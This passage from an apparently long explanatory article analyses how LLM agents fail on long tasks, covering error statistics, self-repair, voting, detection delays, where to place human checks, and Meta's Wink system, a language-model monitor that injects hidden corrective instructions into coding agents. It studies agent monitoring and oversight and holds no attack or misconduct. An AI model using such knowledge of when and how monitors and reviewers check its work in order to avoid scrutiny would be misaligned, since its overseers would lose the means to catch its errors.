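|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT 4.1 | 25.3% | 21.0% | 7.8% |

If the failure rate had stayed at its first-round-trip level, 77% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs would have had a critical failure by the end, but only 50% did. Part of the drop in the failure rate comes from combining easy and hard fields, since most models edit Python files without loss but do badly in many other fields.

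Repetition probably explains another part. Most sets of documents came with fewer than ten different edits, so later round trips reused earlier edits. In a separate test, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit ten times. The score fell 6 points on the first round trip and 7 more over the other nine, ending at 87, compared with 67 when the edits varied. This may be because an edit that worked once tends to work again, or because a damaging edit has already done its damage the first time.

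The type of edit was a poor predictor of its risk. In 14,973 single round trips by GPT 5.2, edits that split or merged documents had the strongest negative correlation with the score, but that correlation was only −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Complexity was a clearer predictor at the extremes, where edits that required one kind of operation averaged 94.0% and those that required five averaged 82.6%.

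### Key tokens

A similar argument about uneven risk applies to the individual tokens a model writes. If every token had the same independent chance of error, long texts would almost never be correct. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject this picture and divide a text of n tokens into two groups. The m key tokens depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and have an error rate e₁. The others mostly follow from grammar and the surrounding words, and have a much lower error rate e₂. Then

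P(all correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)^m (1 − e₂)^(n−m).

The estimate of m comes from Fang and colleagues, who found that a long context makes a substantial difference to a model's prediction for only about 9% of tokens. If those tokens fail 1% of the time and the rest never do, a text of 1,000 tokens is entirely correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token fails 1% of the time.

But a fixed share of key tokens only slows the exponential decay. Doubling the text to 2,000 tokens also doubles the number of key tokens, so the chance of success falls from 40% to its square, 16%, as the exponential law requires. The curve changes shape only if m grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, and describe three possibilities:

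- If m grows with the logarithm of n, success declines as a power of n.
- If m grows with the square root of n, success follows a Weibull curve with shape 0.5.
- If m stops growing, because a text needs only so many important decisions, success eventually stops declining.

All three also require the error rate on ordinary tokens to fall towards zero quickly enough. If it stayed at 0.01%, the chance of getting every ordinary token right would halve every 6,900 tokens.

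Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred their curves from other people's findings and that nobody has measured m and both error rates on one benchmark. They also leave it to future work to extend their argument from tokens to agents' actions. Based on their argument, it would be useful to count the consequential decisions in agent tasks of different lengths. If a task with ten times as many steps has only three times as many such decisions, estimating its risk from the number of steps would overstate the risk.

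### Failures at a known stage

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model but not an empirically confirmed law. It cites one study as evidence that failures cluster at a particular stage and another as evidence that agents aren't memoryless. A supervisor can plan before the run for a hazard that depends on the stage of the work, but has to look at what the agent has done if the hazard depends on the state of the run.

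*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 attempts by seven models to fix real software problems. It compared each attempt with the project developers' own fix and sorted the failures by how far the agent got. In some, the agent never opened the right files. In others, it opened them but did not read the right functions, or read those functions but edited the wrong place. In the rest, it edited the right functions but wrote incorrect code.

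The table shows GPT-5's results in the SWE-Agent framework on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python problems, and PolyBench Verified has 382 problems in four programming languages. The middle column treats the stages as consecutive and assumes that the 330 successful SWE-bench attempts passed through all of them.

| Where the attempt failed | Share of SWE-bench failures | Failure rate among attempts that got this far | Share of PolyBench failures |
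|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the files | 7% | 2% | 19% |
| Reading the functions | 4% | 1% | 41% |
| Choosing where to edit | 21% | 7% | 9% |
| Writing the correct code | 68% | 25% | 31% |

On SWE-bench, the last stage was by far the riskiest. The stages are kinds of work that agents move back and forth between, so this result doesn't give a hazard per step. The last stage also includes every failure that the first three don't explain. The pattern was different on PolyBench, where GPT-5 failed most often at reading. A supervisor who relied on the SWE-bench result and checked only the finished code would find many of PolyBench's failures late.

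Kim and colleagues examined 914 SWE-bench failures in which agents had edited the right functions. In 40% of them, the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress, a pattern they call coherence collapse. In 266 cases, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived. In another 97, it wrote something close to the correct fix and then overwrote or damaged it, typically six steps later. In five of those 97 cases, the agent had written exactly the developers' fix, and all five fixes passed the benchmark's tests when the researchers recovered them.

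These losses depend more on whether the agent already has a working fix than on how far the run has progressed, because only a working fix can be lost through further editing. Saving any version that passes the tests would preserve the fix. But the benchmark supplies those tests, and someone fixing a new bug may not have any that show whether a fix is correct.

### Warning signs

Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, looked for a warning sign: an agent notices a conflict and carries on without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out how the variables in a dataset influence each other, knowing that nothing influences variable U. Its algorithm produced two arrows pointing at U. The agent noted the contradiction, reversed the arrows without asking what had gone wrong, and failed the task.

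The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 flag such moments in 44 runs of a Qwen3.5 model on command-line tasks. Of the 16 flagged runs, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 others (46%). In 43 runs of a Gemma 4 model, the difference was smaller (75% against 55%) and could easily be due to chance.

Even the Qwen result is weak evidence that the hazard rises during a run. The judge read each run to the end, so its flags were not predictions. Long runs gave the judge more chances to flag a conflict and also failed more often. Hard tasks probably cause both conflicts and failures, so a flag may identify a task that was risky from the first step. Counting words such as "however" and "wait" separated failures from successes about as well as the flags did.

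Step-by-step labels give more direct evidence. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software work, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. In both settings, an error was more than ten times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one.

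If the chance of a wrong step depended only on the previous step, wrong steps would come in bursts averaging 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in computer use. Bursts this short would average out over hundreds of steps, leaving the survival curve close to exponential. But differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same figures, and those differences don't average out.

A survival curve can look exponential even when a run's state predicts its failure. Suppose a warning sign appears with a 1% chance at every step, and the run always fails nine steps later. After the first nine steps, the hazard is constant at 1%, so an analyst who sees only run lengths would find almost no departure from a constant failure rate. But a supervisor watching the runs would know that a run with a warning has at most nine steps left, while one without a warning has 109 on average.

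### Where to put human checks

In the example with five risky steps, suppose a human can review five steps per task and corrects any error found there. Reviewing the risky steps raises the completion rate from 54% to 91%. Five evenly spaced reviews that all land on routine steps raise it by only 0.3 percentage points. If the reviewer recognises only two of the risky steps and uses the other three reviews on routine ones, the rate is 66%.

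The advantage is smaller if each check covers all the work since the previous one. Five evenly spaced checks would then catch the same errors, but the reviewer would have to read all 100 steps, and the agent would typically build on a mistake for about ten steps before anyone found it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. The median position of that error was 18% of the way through the run. A constant error rate would give the same median if runs averaged about 3.7 such errors, because the first of several errors tends to come early, so the median alone doesn't show that early steps are riskier. In either case, a check at the halfway point would have come too late to prevent most of these errors.

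Warning signs tend to appear much later. In the failed Qwen runs that Pandya and colleagues' judge flagged, the first flag came 84% of the way through, typically nine steps before the end. That could be early enough to stop a harmful final action, but most of the work is already done by then. The judge also missed 13 of the 28 failures. The first error is hard to find even in a recorded run, and harder in a long one. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding it on the longest quarter of runs.

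The most practical places to check are therefore steps that people can identify without a forecast, such as plan approval. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code fit this, since users reject plans far more often than individual actions.

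## Recovered errors and errors noticed late

A human has to fix only the errors that an agent doesn't repair itself. If the agent makes an error with chance p at each step and repairs it with chance r, the chance that a step ends the run is

p(1 − r).

With p = 2% and no repairs, the average run lasts 50 steps. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, the hazard drops to 0.2% and the average run lasts 500 steps. A run of that length contains about ten errors, and the agent repairs nine of them. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 95% would double the average length, as would halving the error rate.

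If an agent makes errors at a constant rate and repairs a fixed share of them, the unrepaired errors also occur at a constant rate, so the time between human interventions is still exponentially distributed. This holds only if every error has the same chance of repair and repairs are quick compared with the time between errors.

The hazard can still become constant when repairs take several steps. Wang and colleagues, who traced 95 failed runs back to their earliest errors, illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The agent then repairs 25/30, or 83%, of its errors, so the simple formula predicts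 a hazard of 0.5% (3% × 5/30). In the model, the hazard is zero at the first step, reaches 0.45% by step 10 and settles at 0.46%, so the survival curve is exponential after a short delay.

A constant chance of repair is a more doubtful assumption. Suppose an agent repairs 99% of its errors on half of its tasks and 81% on the other half. The average is still 90%, but the mean run lasts 5,000 steps on the first half and 263 on the second. The pooled hazard therefore falls over time, as it does in any mix of easy and hard tasks. If repairs become less likely as mistakes accumulate, the hazard instead rises within each run. Wang and colleagues cite results for the coding agent SWE-agent using GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that gap probably reflects the difficulty of the edits.

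### How often agents recover

Agents working alone repair far fewer than 90% of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks, and corrected all of its errors in 14.2% of the runs that had any. In *When to Intervene?*, agents repaired 55% of their errors in desktop tasks and 33% on websites, often within a few steps. If every unrepaired error ended the run, repair rates of 19%, 33% and 55% would make the average run 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2 times as long. The measured repair rates may be slightly too low, because an agent has little time to repair an error made near the end of a run. In 172 of the 725 repairs in *When to Intervene?*, the agent showed no sign of noticing the error and resolved it by continuing with the task.

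Most successful runs nevertheless involve recovering from an error, at least in command-line work. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Every failed run contained an error by definition, so only about 10% of all runs were free of errors, although 34% succeeded. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, and failed repairs took a median of 12.

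An agent can repair an error and still fail the task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured both outcomes in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. ALFWorld's built-in planner calculates how many steps remain to the goal, and Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it increased that number. They ran two small models with a limit of 50 steps per task.

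| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in all runs | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Average position of the first error, as a share of the run | 35% | 20% |
| Runs with an error in which the plan returned to its earlier length | 60% | 63% |
| Success in runs with an error | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Success in runs with an early first error | 2.9% | 5.6% |

The agents usually got back to where they had been before the error, but rarely completed the task. Lin and colleagues say this is because undoing the damage left the agents too few steps to finish. Task difficulty may also explain part of it. The completion rates of 3% and 6% don't measure r, because an agent that runs out of steps doesn't necessarily need a human. The recovery rates of 60% and 63% are closer to r, although they leave out errors that the planner doesn't register.

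A limit on how many errors an agent can undo changes the shape of the survival curve as well as the average length of a run. Suppose an agent can undo two errors but not a third, and makes an error every 50 steps on average. Its run then fails at the third error, after 150 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 86 steps. The hazard is zero for the first two steps and then rises, even though the chance of making an error at each step stays constant.

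### Automatic correction at Meta

Software can also correct an agent before a human has to. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a system that Meta uses with its internal coding agents. A language model reads the agent's run at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. It checks for departures from the user's instructions, endless loops and repeated tool failures. Nanda and colleagues found these problems in about 29% of 42,920 runs. When Wink detects a problem, it adds instructions to the agent's context that the user doesn't see. For example, it might instruct an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file to use the contents it already has.

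Meta tested Wink for 15 days on live work, with half of the traffic as a control group. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when Wink was on (p = 0.014). The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session.

The reduction in interventions is small given how often the agents recovered. After a single automatic correction, 90.9% of agents stopped the unwanted behaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps. In runs with several corrections, the recovery rate was 79.1%, partly because a correction that fails tends to lead to another. If Wink had raised r from 50% to 90% for every error that requires a human, interventions would have fallen by 80%.

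But the recovery rates have no control group, and some of these agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues saw corrections arrive after the agent had solved the problem. Engineers also intervene for reasons that Wink doesn't address, and some corrections made the agent stop and ask the user a question. A separate comparison better shows Wink's effect on the agents' behaviour. The detector found problems in 18.6% of its checks when Wink only monitored the agent and in 15.1% when it also corrected the agent, a reduction of about a fifth.

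The mean free path may not have grown at all. If the amount of agent work per session had stayed the same, 4.2% fewer interventions per session would have lengthened the average interval by 4.4%. But the agents' running time per session also fell by 4.3%, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). If both estimates are accurate, the two changes cancel out, and the rate of interventions per minute of agent work stayed the same.

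### A million steps without an error

Voting can prevent errors far more reliably than agents repair them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the model had to get every one right.

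Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers for each step until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is wrong with chance p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the wrong answer gets ahead by k votes first is

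1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.2%, for example, and the system takes one answer per step, the mean free path is 500 steps and the chance of completing the puzzle is about 10⁻⁹¹². With k = 3, the chance of an error per step falls to 8 in a billion, the mean free path rises to 124 million steps, and the chance of completing the puzzle rises to 99.2%. In the formula p(1 − r), voting acts like a repair rate of 99.9996%. Raising the required lead k by one vote makes errors about 500 times rarer, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The system made no errors in the actual run.

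Voting works here because each subtask is small. With p = 0.2%, an answer covering 1,000 moves would be entirely correct only 13.5% of the time, so the system would need many more answers to find a winner. Small subtasks also keep the model's earlier work out of its context, where old mistakes could cause new ones. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, as the exponential law requires.

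The calculation assumes that errors in the votes on a step are independent. In a preliminary test, the model answered each of 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two answers were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, both of which suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

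A single step could have ruined the run if the model kept giving the same wrong answer to it. If the model gives that answer 60% of the time, the correct answer wins by three votes only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance. Voting also helped only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, possibly because all the votes came from a model reading the same earlier mistakes.

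The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. Its whole state fits in a few lines, the system can tell whether two answers match, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important real tasks can be split into such small steps. A software project has no equivalent list of moves, and voting would not correct a shared misunderstanding of what the user wants.

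### Errors that surface late

Nobody can respond to an error before noticing it. In the 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs, Zhao and colleagues identified the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median step 12) and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The median run length was 27 steps. In 39% of these runs, the first two fell on the same step, so the agent had no chance to recover after the decisive error.

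In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the site to the repository. A human who noticed the problem then would have recorded 22 steps of successful work, although the command had failed at step 2.

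When Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor runs but showed it only the beginning of each, it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the run was beyond recovery. Wang and colleagues found a median delay of 67% of the run's length between an error entering a run and surfacing. Their definition makes long delays likely, because they often date the symptom to the final answer even if there was an earlier clue. In 72% of their failed runs, the agents had already received evidence against the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model made these annotations, and no human checked them.

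*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* argues that agents fail long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. In the formula p(1 − r), this would mean a low r rather than a rising p.

Late detection bends the survival curve even if errors themselves follow the exponential law. Suppose an agent makes a serious error after 20 minutes on average and a human notices it after another 10, with both times exponentially distributed and independent. The average interval between interventions is 30 minutes. Independent variances add, so the standard deviation is √(20² + 10²) = 22 minutes, whereas an exponential distribution with the same mean would have one of 30. The probability that nobody has intervened by minute t is

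S(t) = 2exp(−t/20) − exp(−t/10).

| Measure | Error plus delay | Exponential with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard at the start | 0% per minute | 3.3% per minute |
| Hazard at minute 10 | 2.8% per minute | 3.3% per minute |
| Hazard at minute 30 | 4.4% per minute | 3.3% per minute |
| Interventions in the first 5 minutes | 5% | 15% |
| Intervals longer than 90 minutes | 2.2% | 5.0% |

The hazard starts at zero because an intervention requires two events, an error and its discovery. It then rises towards 5% per minute, the rate at which errors occur. Very short and very long intervals are both rarer than under the exponential law. Mixing tasks of different difficulty has the opposite effect, so it can mask the effect of late detection in pooled data if the tasks differ enough.

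Detection delay also makes the mean free path a misleading measure of an agent's quality. In this example, the measured interval includes the third of the time that the agent spends building on an error. If better monitoring cut the delay from 10 minutes to 2, the average interval would fall from 30 minutes to 22, even though the agent was just as reliable and wasted less work. If the supervisor stopped paying attention, the interval would grow and the agent would appear to be better.

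### Work that gets worse gradually

Some work deteriorates without any single serious error. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models the quality Q of a system of AI agents as a steady decline with random fluctuations:

dQ = −μ dt + ν dW.

Here μ is the rate of decline, ν the size of the fluctuations and W a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. A human has to intervene when Q first falls below the minimum acceptable level. If Q starts a distance B above that level, the mean time to intervention is

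B/μ.

Azevedo calculates the mean time to intervention for a reconstructed software workflow. The workflow's best achievable quality is 0.86. Subtracting the minimum acceptable quality of 0.75 and another 0.046 for the workflow's complexity leaves a buffer of 0.064. Quality declines by 0.012 per unit of time, so the mean time to intervention is 5.3 units. Larger fluctuations don't change this mean, because they bring some interventions forward and delay others.

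The full distribution of this first-passage time is the inverse Gaussian, with density

f(t) = B/(ν√(2πt³)) × exp(−(B − μt)²/(2ν²t)).

Its standard deviation divided by its mean is ν/√(Bμ). With ν = 0.01, the standard deviation in Azevedo's example is 1.9 units, about a third of the mean. In the first two units, 0.35% of runs would need a human, compared with 31% under an exponential distribution with the same mean. The hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards μ²/(2ν²).

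Larger fluctuations can hide this pattern. At ν = 0.028, the standard deviation roughly equals the mean, as it does under the exponential law. But early interventions are still much rarer than the law predicts, so an analyst needs to check the start of the survival curve as well as the spread of run lengths.

In this model, a run can become more likely to fail the longer it has lasted, so a restart that restores the full buffer every two units would prevent most interventions when ν = 0.01. Scheduled restarts would prevent none under the exponential law, because its hazard is constant.

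Azevedo tested the model only in simulations based on its own assumptions. The mean time was inversely proportional to the rate of decline, as predicted, but the formula overestimated the mean time by about 20%. In the model, quality declines because the work or the agents change over a period of operation, so applying it to a single run requires also assuming that quality declines steadily within the run.

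The studies of failed runs were designed to look for a decisive or earliest error, so their apparent support for sudden errors over gradual decline may reflect that design. *Locating Hidden Failures* acknowledges that this approach simplifies failures with several causes or no single starting point. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent error that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. Researchers could distinguish sudden errors from gradual decline by scoring the state of the work at regular intervals, since the score should drop sharply once after a decisive error but fall steadily during gradual decline.
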